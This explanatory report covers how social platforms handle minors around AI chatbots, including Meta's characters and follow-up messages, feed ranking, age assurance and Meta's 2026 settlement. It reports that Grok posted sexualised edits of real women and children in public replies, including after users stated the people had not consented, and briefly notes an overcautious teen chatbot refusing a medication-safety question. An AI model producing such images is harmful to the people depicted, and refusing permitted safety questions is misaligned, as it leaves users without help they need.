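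A directory of characters gives the user more choice. People who made a character in Meta's AI Studio could keep it private or show it publicly on Instagram and Facebook, according to Chang and Ke in *Meta tests proactive chat AI to deepen user engagement*. A teen who taps a character in such a directory has chosen that contact, although the platform decided which characters to show her and in what order. The platform could limit a teen's directory to characters that its staff have checked, or close it to teens altogether. Since January 2026, Meta has paused access to characters for users it recognises as teens, which in effect closes the directory to them.

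A shared link can bypass the directory. Suppose a classmate sends Ella, the fictional 14-year-old, a link to a character that the app would never have suggested to her. She knows little about the character and is probably relying on her classmate's judgement when she decides whether to tap the link. If the platform checks ages only when it fills the directory, the link takes her straight into the chat. The platform should check the age of the person opening the link, whoever sent it.

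Users could start a chat with one of Meta's celebrity personas by searching for it in their messages or by clicking a button on its profile page, according to Seer Interactive's *The Chatter About Meta AI's Chatbot*. A fan who clicked the button on a page showing the tennis player Naomi Osaka's face chose to start a chat, but she may have thought she was writing to Osaka. A clear explanation before the first message would help, but it might not be enough for a child like the nine-year-old who thought Billie was Kendall Jenner using another name. Using invented faces would keep users from mistaking a persona for the celebrity it resembles.

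### When the chatbot writes first

In July 2025 Business Insider reported, from internal documents, that Meta was training chatbots made in AI Studio to send unsolicited messages to users. Alignerr, a training-data company, worked on the project under the name "Omni". The project aimed to bring people back to the apps and improve retention, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). The chatbots could refer to earlier conversations. Windows Report's *AI might not be your best friend* gives an example of a chatbot wishing the user "a harmonious day" and offering film suggestions.

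The documents allowed a chatbot to send one follow-up, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, according to The Decoder. Meta confirmed the test. It told reporters that chatbots sent follow-ups only after the user had started a conversation and within 14 days of the first contact, and that they stopped if the user did not answer the first one, according to TechCentral.ie.

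These rules prevent a character from messaging a user who has never talked to it. But a user who starts a conversation hasn't necessarily chosen to have the character resume it a week later. Five messages are weak evidence that she wants to hear more, since she could send that many in two minutes while criticizing the character's jokes. If the limit applied separately to each character, a teen who had tried ten of them could receive ten follow-ups.

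A limit on the number of messages also doesn't restrict their content. A follow-up about films is harmless to most people, but a chatbot that can refer to past conversations could ask a lonely 14-year-old whether her friend has written back yet, which would be much harder to ignore. Meta could leave follow-ups off until the user turns them on for a particular character. The pause on characters should keep these messages away from teens for now, except those Meta mistakes for adults.

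### Applying the rules for strangers to chatbots

Platforms already restrict how adults can reach minors they don't know. In its federal complaint, Snap says that accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds are private and don't share location unless the user changes the settings. Teens must be friends before they can tag each other. Users under 16 can't have a public profile. The public posts of 16- and 17-year-olds are recommended only to friends, followers and people who share a friend with them. Another type of rule blocks messages to minors from adults they aren't connected to.

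All of these rely on the social graph, where an adult stranger can be identified because he has no link to the minor. My AI was among the minor's friends from the start, so a rule about unconnected accounts would never have applied to it. The ICO's decision quotes a Snap document that describes My AI as an "AI best friend".

Privacy settings that hide information from other users can also fail to hide it from a chatbot. Snapchat's Ghost Mode hides a user's location from friends, but the Utah Division of Consumer Protection found a Snap support page stating that My AI still receives the location if the user shares it with the app. Snap told the ICO that the chatbot gets only the city or region. A teen who turns on Ghost Mode could reasonably think that My AI receives no location data.

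| Rule for adult strangers | Does it restrict a chatbot? | Equivalent rule for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A teen's account is private by default | Barely, because the platform can give the chatbot her data directly | The chatbot receives no location or profile data until she agrees |
| An unconnected adult cannot message her | No, if the platform puts the chatbot in her chat list | The chatbot stays out of her chats until she adds it |
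| Recommendations depend on shared friends | Weakly, because many classmates may follow the same character | Following a character does not count as a shared friend |
| She can block someone for good | Only if she can remove the chatbot completely | Removal is permanent unless she reverses it |

One reason for the rules on strangers is that they let a minor decide who may start a conversation with her, and this applies to chatbots too. It applies most strongly to user-made characters, since the person who wrote the persona may be the kind of adult whose messages the platform would block. The rules also address dangers that My AI cannot pose, such as someone waiting outside a girl's school or demanding money for her photographs.

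Requiring teens to add a chatbot themselves would make some of them less likely to get help. A boy who is having panic attacks might never search for a chatbot, but he might write to one already in his chat list, and it might give him a helpline number. A platform could keep some of that benefit by offering the chatbot on its help page or by inviting him once to add it. If he declined, the platform would have to stop asking, because an invitation that appears every time he opens the app is much the same as a pinned chatbot.

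## What do recommendation feeds, public replies and group chats add?

Ella, the fictional 14-year-old, could avoid every chatbot in her app and still see AI-generated content. Her feed may include images that strangers made with AI. A chatbot may reply publicly under a post she is reading, or her uncle may ask one a question in the family group chat. Someone else writes the prompt each time, so safeguards that depend on what Ella types don't apply.

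### How a feed chooses posts

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, explains how Facebook selects posts from accounts that a user may not follow. The system gathers some of Facebook's public posts, leaving out those that break the Community Standards, which are Facebook's general rules, or the Recommendation Guidelines, which cover what it may suggest. It then collects signals about the user, such as how long she has looked at videos on each topic. Models use these signals to predict how she would respond to each post, and the posts with the highest predicted value go to the top of her feed.

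Meta (2023) said the recommendation system had tens of billions of items to choose from across Facebook and Instagram, and more than 20% of what people saw in their feeds already came from accounts they didn't follow.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how ranking works. Suppose the system gives one point for a predicted like and five for a predicted share. A video about drawing has a 10% chance of a like from Ella and a 1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A video of a cruel prank has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The feed shows the prank first, although Ella is less likely to like it.

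The predictions Meta lists include whether the user will share a post, screenshot it or spend longer looking at it. None is about whether the post suits the user's age, so keeping unsuitable posts away from teens depends largely on the filter.

Posts from friends go through a different system. It starts with everything the user's friends, Pages and groups have shared, except posts flagged under the Community Standards, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. If a classmate posts an AI-made image that Facebook would allow but not recommend, Ella can still receive it because they are friends.

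### Where a chatbot enters the feed

The recommender system can suggest an AI character the way it suggests a video, which is how Ella found her sarcastic older brother character. Meta's pause on characters closes this route for users it identifies as teens, because it has removed their entry points to AI Studio, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

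Feeds can also recommend content that a chatbot made. When someone posts an AI-made picture or a conversation with a chatbot, people who had no part in making it may see it. Suppose a 50-year-old man asks a chatbot how to fast safely before an operation and then shares the answer. The advice suited him, but a 14-year-old who is trying to lose weight may read it without seeing his question or his doctor's instructions. A check on the original reply can't catch this, so the platform should check the post again before recommending it to teens.

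PPC Land reports that X has switched to a recommender system based on the technology behind its chatbot, Grok, and that European regulators are examining the risks of the change.

Finally, chatbot conversations are a source of data about users. Scrolling past videos reveals a user's interests indirectly, but she may tell a chatbot outright that she can't sleep.

### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see. Meta (2025) announced the change in October 2025, and it took effect on 16 December. In the company's example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that users could opt out only by not using Meta AI. The launch excluded the UK, the European Union and South Korea,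 according to Tech.co's *Meta Will Start Using Your AI Chats to Target Ads at You*.

Meta promises not to use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects to show people ads, but this promise does not cover the rest of the feed. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) makes a similar distinction for "information with special protections" that users choose to provide, which the company uses to personalise its products but not to show ads. A woman who tells Meta AI about her depression should not see ads for antidepressants as a result, but she might see more videos about depression.

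Teens have stronger protection from targeted advertising. In *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023), Meta promised to use only teens' age and location to show them ads, not their activity in its apps. If that rule still applies, Ella's conversations about hiking would not lead to ads for boots.

The 2023 rule doesn't cover ordinary posts, however. When Roytburg reported on the risks to younger users, a Meta spokesperson pointed out that Instagram gives teens the strictest sensitive-content setting by default, and that those under 16 need a parent's permission to change it. This setting limits which posts a teen may see, but it doesn't stop Meta from using the teen's chats to choose among the rest. The 2025 announcement makes no exception for teens, so their chats presumably do shape their feeds wherever the change applies.

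An earlier promise about teens shows why outsiders should test such rules. In July 2021 Facebook said that advertisers could target teens only by age, gender and location. A letter from US Senator Markey's office then cited research suggesting that Facebook itself was still using teens' personal information to decide which ads to show them. The 2023 promise covers Meta's own choices as well as advertisers', so it would close that gap if Meta keeps it. Researchers could test it by setting up two accounts with the same teen age and location, chatting about hiking on only one, and comparing the ads and posts each receives over the next month.

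Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Roytburg that the policy gives Meta more reason to keep people chatting and to nudge them into disclosing things that help it target them. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that Meta AI does so. Meta replied that no ads would appear in the conversations, but a company can still profit from a long conversation by showing better-targeted ads elsewhere.

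The policy also affects people who never talk to Meta AI. Naidu (2025) notes in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that the data Instagram collects includes what others tell Meta's AI about a user. If Ella's cousin names her when asking Meta AI how to support a relative who has stopped eating, the company may hold information about Ella's health that she never gave it.

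### How small percentages add up

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a teen sees 50 items a day in her feed and 0.2% of them are unsuitable for her age. She would see one unsuitable item every ten days. If 20 million teens like her use the platform, together they would see two million unsuitable items a day.

If the platform adds a filter that removes 90% of unsuitable items before ranking, each teen sees one every 100 days. But ranking can undo part of this. If unsuitable items hold teens' attention so well that ranking makes them five times as likely to appear, each teen sees one every 20 days.

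| Invented case | Unsuitable share of items seen | One teen sees one every | Total seen per day by 20 million teens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.2% | 10 days | 2 million |
| Filter removes 90% | 0.02% | 100 days | 200,000 |
| Same filter, but ranking favours unsuitable items fivefold | 0.1% | 20 days | 1 million |

Exposure also varies widely between teens, because a personalised feed shows people more of what they have watched before. Suppose half of the million items in the last row go to 1% of the teens. Those 200,000 teens would each see an average of 2.5 unsuitable items a day, while the others would each see about one every 40 days. A platform that published only the overall average would look much safer than it is for the 1%.

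A filter can also remove suitable items by mistake. Out of 100,000 items, 200 are unsuitable, and the filter removes 180 of them. If it also removes 1% of the suitable items, it loses 998 of them, more than five for every unsuitable item it catches. Most teens would never notice, because other posts fill the gaps. The loss is more serious if the filter removes a video of someone describing their recovery from an eating disorder.

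### Rabbit holes and faulty filters

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. Repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm vulnerable adults and minors. The finding covers both how TikTok assessed this risk and what it did to reduce it. TikTok can still contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

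Fortune (2025) reported Instagram's main recent change, which restricts teen accounts to PG-13 content by default. This rule can keep out a violent or sexual video, but a video of someone crying about a lonely weekend would probably pass, as would the 40 similar ones after it. To interrupt a run of similar videos, a platform has to limit how much of one subject a teen sees in a row or let her turn personalisation off. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the attorneys general includes a non-personalised feed option.

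Chat data could make rabbit holes worse. A recommender system normally has to infer that a teen is sad from what she watches. If she tells a chatbot that she has no friends, the system could recommend videos about loneliness before she has watched any. Meta could avoid this by not using such conversations to personalize teens' feeds, just as it already doesn't use conversations about health to personalize anyone's ads.

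Faults in a filter are easier to repair. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, found that under certain conditions, X accounts that had not proved their age could still open pornography meant to be behind an age check. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X immediately changed its systems and now consistently blocks accounts that have not completed an age check. Ofcom is still monitoring the checks. Its staff could confirm this repair by trying to open the material, whereas testing for rabbit holes takes weeks of watching what accounts receive.

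### Grok's public replies

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X. When a user mentions it under someone else's post, it replies there in public. This can be useful when, for example, a reader asks Grok to check a post's doubtful claim about a vaccine, because everyone who sees the post can also see the answer.

The same arrangement let users humiliate people publicly. From May 2025, some users asked Grok to edit photographs of women to make them appear to be in underwear or bikinis. The requests became a craze in late December. A user only had to reply to a photo with a few words such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. The woman's followers could see it, and anyone reading the thread could try the same request on another photo.

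The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days, according to LexisNexis. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same organisation's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. If both figures describe the same set of images, about one in 130 showed a child.

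AI Forensics, a research group in Paris, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The 53% is not a measure of abuse, because it would include a man who asked Grok to put him in swimming trunks as a joke. Even so, these failures were common enough that people could find them without searching.

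On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, but other users could still edit photos with a separate button on X and in Grok's own app. On 14 January, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. Many of the images that caused the outcry showed people in bikinis or transparent clothing, so his statement, even if accurate, did not address most of the complaints. The same day, X announced it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

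The subscriber limit reduced the number of people who could make such images but did not protect the people in them. The later ban addressed that problem but did not fully work. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-made images were still on Grok's platform. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

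### Minors who never used Grok

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out that users made these images from ordinary photos posted online. A girl without an X account could therefore appear in one if her swimming club had posted a team photo or an aunt had shared birthday pictures. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge. By that month, Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok's images, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material.

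Most protections for minors on social platforms, such as age checks, teen settings and parental supervision, apply to minors as users. But the person who asks for a sexualized image of a minor may well be an adult. Even if X had correctly identified every user's age, a 30-year-old could still have asked Grok to undress a 13-year-old in a photo.

X's own risk reports had this blind spot, according to Vergnolle. The EU requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. In its three reports, X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform, and never mentioned Grok. In one, it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

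The image tool itself has to protect the people in the pictures. Refusing to undress any real person protects adults as well as minors, and the tool doesn't have to judge anyone's age. If it refused sexual edits only when the person looked under 18, it would have to tell from a photo whether a girl is 17 or 19, and it would often be wrong. An adult who wants to see himself in a swimsuit would lose a small convenience. Platforms could also let people block AI edits of photos they have posted, although this wouldn't help a girl whose picture someone else uploaded.

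### The investigations of X

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the UK's Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. Three days later Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions but said the investigation would continue. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside the question of whether X had met its separate duties to protect children from harmful content, and made no findings on it.

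The narrower case still covers the most serious harm to minors, child sexual abuse material, because it is illegal content. Ofcom is examining whether X did enough to protect the children in the images. For now, it has stopped pursuing whether X adequately protected children who might see pornography. As of its October update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision against X. If it finds a violation, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

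Ofcom could act partly because Grok was inside a social network. The law firm Katten explains that British law treats AI-made content that users share on a social platform like anything else they post. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the stand-alone Grok service for producing illegal images. The law could thus cover a picture in a public reply on X but not the same picture in a private conversation in Grok's app.

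In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned other technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

The EU opened its own case on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it should have sent them a risk report beforehand. The Commission also widened an investigation of X's recommender systems it had opened in December 2023. An official said X's restrictions had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The case was still undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people was taking effect.

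Vergnolle argues that the EU may need to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones. The risk assessments support this view, because the law already required X to look for such dangers. However, a ban on a particular kind of tool is easier to enforce than a duty to assess risks, which leaves room for argument about which risks a company should have foreseen and how much it should have done.

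Some other authorities acted faster. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

### One 14-year-old and five adults

Ella is in a family group chat with her parents, grandmother, aunt and uncle. Her uncle asks the chatbot to write a dirty toast for a friend's wedding. Later, her aunt asks it whether she can drink wine with her new sleeping tablets. Ella will read both answers, so the platform has to decide whose age determines what the chatbot may write.

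In a group chat, the chatbot may have little evidence of who is there. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) explained that Meta AI joined only when someone asked it to and read only the messages that addressed it. This protects the family's privacy, but the model would not have seen Ella's complaint about her ninth-grade exam ten minutes earlier, so any information about her age would have to come from the platform.

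One possible rule is to apply the strictest settings of any member, so everyone in Ella's group gets the teen version. Refusing the uncle's toast matters little, but an overcautious teen version might also refuse to answer the aunt's question about her tablets. The rule can also reveal that a minor is present. In a group of strangers who play the same game, an adult looking for children to contact could ask the chatbot for something mildly adult and infer from its refusal that at least one member is probably under 18.

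Under the strictest-member rule, a small error rate in judging individuals' ages would also give a large share of adults' group chats the teen version. If a platform mistook 2% of adults for minors (an invented figure), it would misjudge at least one member in about 11% of six-adult groups (1 − 0.98⁶) and about 41% of 26-adult groups.

Setting the chatbot's limits by the age of the person asking is simpler, since the platform already has that person's account. The chatbot can then write the uncle's toast and answer the aunt's question. But each reply goes to six people, including Ella, so she reads the toast too. If the chatbot refuses one of her own questions, she can also get an adult cousin to ask it for her.

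A group label would let whoever creates the chat mark it as suitable for all ages or for adults only. Everyone could see the label, and the platform wouldn't need to reveal anybody's age. But the label might be wrong. A group that five adults set up for a birthday party may keep its adult label after someone adds Ella, and a group of 14-year-olds could choose the adult label for themselves. The platform could prevent some of this by removing the adult label whenever a recognised minor joins, but that would again reveal that a minor is there.

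| Rule | What Ella sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest member | Only replies suitable for a teen | Adults lose some useful answers, and a refusal can reveal that a minor is present |
| Person asking | Adult replies whenever an adult asks | She reads what the chatbot would refuse to write for her |
| Group label | Whatever the label allows | The label may be false or out of date |

A better default might be to write every group reply for a general audience, whoever is in the group, and offer the person asking a fuller answer in a private chat. The uncle could get his toast there if his account belongs to an adult. The platform wouldn't need to know every member's age, and a refusal in the group would reveal nothing about who is in it. All-adult groups would lose some jokes, and the uncle could still paste the toast into the family chat, but showing it to his niece would then be his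 decision. The chatbot can answer the aunt's question about wine and sleeping tablets in the group, because the answer is safe for a 14-year-old to read.

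## How does a platform recognise a minor, and the same minor on a second account?

Ella, the fictional 14-year-old, uses the same phone for a second account, on which she claims to be 19. Age assurance, any method of establishing a user's age or age band, could show that this account belongs to a minor. Account matching, which infers that separate accounts belong to one person from devices, phone numbers and similar signals, could link it to her first account.

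### Five kinds of evidence about age

A stated birthday is the easiest evidence of age to collect and reveals the least about the user. It is wrong whenever the user lies, and an 11-year-old who wants an account has an obvious reason to lie.

In age prediction, a model estimates a user's age from behaviour and account data, such as the ages of the user's friends or a post about starting ninth grade. Meta also analyses images. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as expecting the combination of images, text and interactions to "significantly increase" the number of underage accounts it finds. Users don't have to do anything, and the platform can revise its estimate as it gathers evidence. But a new account offers little evidence, and the model may mistake a 30-year-old teacher who posts about ninth-grade exams for one of her pupils. The method also requires software to examine the posts of adults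 whose age nobody has questioned.

For face-based estimation, the user takes a selfie or short video, and a model estimates their age without needing to identify them. Yoti and Persona are among the companies that work with technology firms on these checks. The estimate is a range, which is a problem when the user is close to the age limit. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* cites Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that opposes broad age-check mandates. Bhatia pointed out that a range of 15 to 19 doesn't help a platform that needs to know whether someone is 18. She also wrote that these systems are more likely to misjudge trans and nonbinary people, people of colour and people whose disabilities affect their appearance.

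An ID check gives an exact date of birth, but the document also shows a name and often an address. It works better for proving that someone is an adult than for recognising a teen, since many teens have no ID of their own and their parents keep their passports. A stolen passport photo is also worse than a stolen selfie. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at one of its contractors might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

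The last kind of evidence is an age signal from Apple or Google, whose operating systems and app stores can pass a user's age band to each app. One check can serve every app on the phone, and each app receives very little information about the user. But the signal can be wrong if the account information is wrong. If Ella's 45-year-old father set up her tablet with his own account, every app on it may receive his age band instead of hers. Google's privacy policy director argued in June 2025 that requiring such signals would expose detailed age data to millions of developers and would not cover desktop computers or pre-installed apps, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours* (2026).

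### Choosing a threshold

A platform that estimates ages has to decide how old someone must look before it treats them as an adult. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a face-based system's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds of its estimates are within three years of the person's true age. The platform could accept anyone whose estimated age is at least 18, or it could require at least 21.

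| True age | Error | Threshold of 18 | Threshold of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Taken for an adult | 16% | 2% |
| 17 | Taken for an adult | 37% | 9% |
| 19 | Taken for a minor | 37% | 75% |
| 25 | Taken for a minor | 1% | 9% |

The higher threshold protects far more 15-year-olds, but it puts three-quarters of 19-year-olds in the teen version. A company can therefore lower its missed-minor rate, the share of 13- to 17-year-olds whom its system takes for adults, by misjudging more adults instead of improving its technology. Reducing both errors would require a better model or a second kind of evidence.

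### The settlement of August 2026

The most detailed public rules on these errors come from Meta's settlement with US attorneys general. Thirty-three states sued the company in October 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to ensnare young people, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. Twenty-nine of them went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The two sides settled eight days later, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment the same day (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026). It took effect on 27 August.

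Fifty-one attorneys general joined the agreement. Meta counts 52 because it includes a separate deal with Texas. Florida and New Mexico did not join. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. It will pay the 51 jurisdictions about $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its main competitors accept similar obligations.

The agreement changes a lot for users whom Meta recognises as teens. The table draws on PPC Land, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

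| Subject | What a recognised teen gets | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together, not counting messaging, settings or videos of at least 22 minutes | A supervising parent |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6am except to messaging and settings, and no push notifications from 10pm to 7am | A supervising parent |
| School hours | Muted notifications from 8am to 3pm on weekdays, from 15 August to 15 June | A supervising parent |
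| Long sessions | Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and a notice after every 15 minutes without a break | Meta may redesign the pauses after a documented assessment |
| Feed | The option of a chronological feed from friends and followed accounts, with a reminder every 90 days | The teen, unless a parent has set it |
| Likes | Hidden counts on all posts | A supervising parent |
| Filters | None that imitate cosmetic surgery | Nobody |
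| Repetitive content | Interruptions to long runs of posts on subjects such as dieting that are harmless one at a time | Not stated |
| Reports of harmful content | A response within six hours to 90% of teens' reports | Not applicable |

Meta must offer the chronological feed and the pauses by late December 2026, and the time limits about two months later. The time limit and night block last five years, and most other terms last ten. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all take on equivalent duties, the daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am.

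Meta says the agreement sets a new standard for the industry but will work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt it too, because teens who meet a limit in one app move to another. Meta (2026) also argues that app stores must give developers verified ages, so that every app can protect the same teens. The point about teens' habits is reasonable, but the app store proposal would also move much of the cost and blame for wrong ages from Meta to Apple and Google. The agreement requires Meta to use reliable signals from both companies, but Meta remains responsible for its own error rates.

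### How many minors Meta may miss

The agreement calls the missed-minor rate the "U18 False Positive Rate". The limits on this rate depend on who made the method. The stricter limits apply from the first year to commercial methods, which Meta licenses from another company.

| Method and deadline | Limit at 13–15 | Missed per million | Limit at 16–17 | Missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, by August 2027 | 3% | 30,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
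| Meta's own, by August 2027 | 7% | 70,000 | 14% | 140,000 |
| Meta's own, by August 2028 | 5% | 50,000 | 10% | 100,000 |

With a commercial method, Meta could treat up to 30,000 of every million 13- to 15-year-olds as adults and still comply. With its own methods, it could treat up to 70,000 as adults after one year and 50,000 after two. The limits are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds because these teenagers are harder to tell from 18-year-olds.

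The agreement's looser limits are meant for methods only Meta could use, such as a prediction from years of someone's Facebook posts. If Meta builds or buys a method that works in essentially the same way as one on the market, the agreement treats that method as commercial, so the looser limits don't apply. If Meta uses a certified commercial method as the vendor specifies and doesn't interfere with it, the agreement presumes that Meta has complied. Meta gets no such presumption for its own methods and has to oversee them continuously.

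The rates exclude "method circumvention". Suppose a commercial method misses exactly 30,000 of the million younger teens, and another 40,000 get past it with an older sister's face or a borrowed driving licence. Meta would then treat 70,000 of them as adults, but its official rate would still be 3%. Separating the two makes some sense, because a face model that correctly judges the sister's age has not made a mistake, but the 14-year-old gets the adult chatbot in both cases.

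New York's rules under its SAFE for Kids Act address circumvention more directly, requiring platforms to detect it with 98% accuracy, according to Zweifel-Keegan. They also limit the share of minors a platform can miss in narrower age bands: 1% at ages 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. A system that missed 2.5% of 14-year-olds would fail in New York but could pass under the settlement. One that missed 14% of 17-year-olds would pass in New York but might push Meta over the settlement's 10% limit for the older band.

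Even so, the percentages aren't directly comparable. According to ComplexDiscovery, New York applies its limits twice, first without inconclusive results and then with them. The second check matters because a system can look accurate by returning inconclusive results for difficult faces. New York's rules take effect on 25 January 2027. Utah passed a law that would require 95% accuracy overall, but a court has blocked it while a lawsuit continues.

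These percentages are legal limits, not measurements of how well Meta's methods work. An accredited outside tester must examine each method every year. Tests of methods that use images must vary lighting and pose, and all tests must measure performance by age, race, gender and disability. If a method missed 12% of a group that makes up a tenth of younger teens, and 2% of the rest, its overall rate would still meet the 3% limit.

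### Accounts without an age check, and second tries

Meta has a year to apply at least one age assurance method to every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states. New users who haven't yet been checked get temporary settings. For the first 14 days, those who claim to be adults have limits on contact from suspicious adults and see recommendations suited to a younger audience.

Sources disagree about what happens after that. Under the clause quoted by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), unassessed users then count as teens "regardless of their stated age", except that those who claim to be adults "shall receive the protections" from the first 14 days. EFF takes this to mean that users who claim to be adults get teen accounts, while PPC Land takes it to mean that they keep only the two protections. PPC Land's reading fits the word "except" better.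 If it is right, Ella's second account would have no time limit or night block until Meta assessed it, and Meta would have less reason to assess it quickly.

The rule is stricter for people whose behaviour arouses suspicion. Meta has to look for users who probably got round an earlier check and ask them to take another one. If a user who seems to be a teen declines, Meta must treat them as a teen from then on. EFF asks what will happen to people with old accounts who refuse a check, and suggests that Meta might accept a Facebook account more than 18 years old as proof of adulthood. This would be less intrusive than most other proofs, but the agreement allows it only if it meets the error limits.

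The agreement also caps repeated attempts, because each extra try gives a minor another chance to pass as an adult. Meta has to stop users after three completed attempts with the same method in 24 hours, four in a month or six in two years. If a 15-year-old had a 3% chance of passing for an adult in each face scan, and each scan were independent, she would have about a 9% chance of passing at least once in three scans and 17% in six. Real scans of the same face are not independent, but she can change her make-up and lighting between attempts. The caps apply to each method separately, so she could fail the face scan six times and then try an ID.

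### Finding the second account

A cap on attempts would be nearly useless if people could get more by opening a new account, so Meta has to count attempts across all accounts it believes belong to the same person.

Meta can easily connect some of those accounts because the user has linked them, for instance in Accounts Center, its page for managing several accounts together. For the rest, it uses what the agreement calls soft matching, in which software looks for shared device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to infer which accounts have the same owner. The agreement commits Meta to keep improving its existing system, Single User Multiple Accounts.

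Matched accounts share one daily allowance. If Ella spends 90 minutes on her first account, she has 30 left on the second. This works only if Meta treats the second account as a teen's, whatever birthday she typed, and Meta would then have no good reason to give that account the adult chatbot. Whether the chatbot should also share its memories of her between the accounts is a separate question.

Matching two accounts used on the same phone is fairly easy. If Ella instead borrows a friend's old phone and registers with a new email address, none of the three signals connects her accounts. Meta might still notice that the new account has the same 40 friends as the old one. To avoid that, Ella would have to give up contact on the platform with the classmates she wants to talk to.

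Soft matching can also link accounts that belong to different people. If two brothers share a tablet, their use could count towards a single two-hour limit, and the younger could be locked out because the older watched videos all afternoon. The right of appeal covers people who claim that Meta has mistaken them for minors, so it may not help the younger brother, who is a minor.

The agreement sets a numerical standard for Meta's errors about age, but not for its errors in matching accounts. Each year, Meta must give an independent auditor data on how well the matching works and explain any decision not to adopt an improvement from elsewhere in the industry. A published limit on both missed and false matches would be a sensible next step.

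A match has more serious consequences for children under 13. When Meta identifies a child under 13, it has to look for her other accounts and check her friends' accounts for more children under 13. If a suspected account contains no reliable evidence of age, Meta has to presume that the user is under 13 unless there is reliable evidence that the report was malicious. A 15-year-old who reads but never posts could therefore lose her account because a classmate reported her.

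Parents learn about some second accounts too. According to EFF, a supervising parent receives any evidence Meta has of suspected secondary accounts, along with the usernames of the teen's contacts. Meta describes something narrower, a notice when a teen links a secondary account. The difference is important to a 16-year-old who keeps a separate account to ask questions about being gay. She would never link it to her main one, but software might match them and her father might receive the evidence. EFF accepts that supervision may work for teens who have safe relationships with their parents and objects on behalf of those who don't. A parent who has not set up supervision gets no notice in either case. (Supervision of AI chats has its own rules.)

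### Adults taken for teens

The agreement doesn't limit how many adults Meta may misclassify as minors. The hypothetical face-based system with a threshold of 21 would meet both commercial limits but misclassify three-quarters of 19-year-olds as minors. Even a 3% error rate would put three million adults in teen accounts if Meta assessed 100 million.

An adult mistaken for a teen is worse off than a real teen in one respect, because only a supervising parent can loosen most of the teen settings. A 25-year-old nurse who wants to look at Instagram during a night shift is unlikely to have such a parent. The nurse can appeal, and the agreement requires Meta to make the appeal easy to find, decide it "in a timely manner" and give its reasons. That timing is much less exact than the six-hour target the agreement sets for teens' reports of harmful content.

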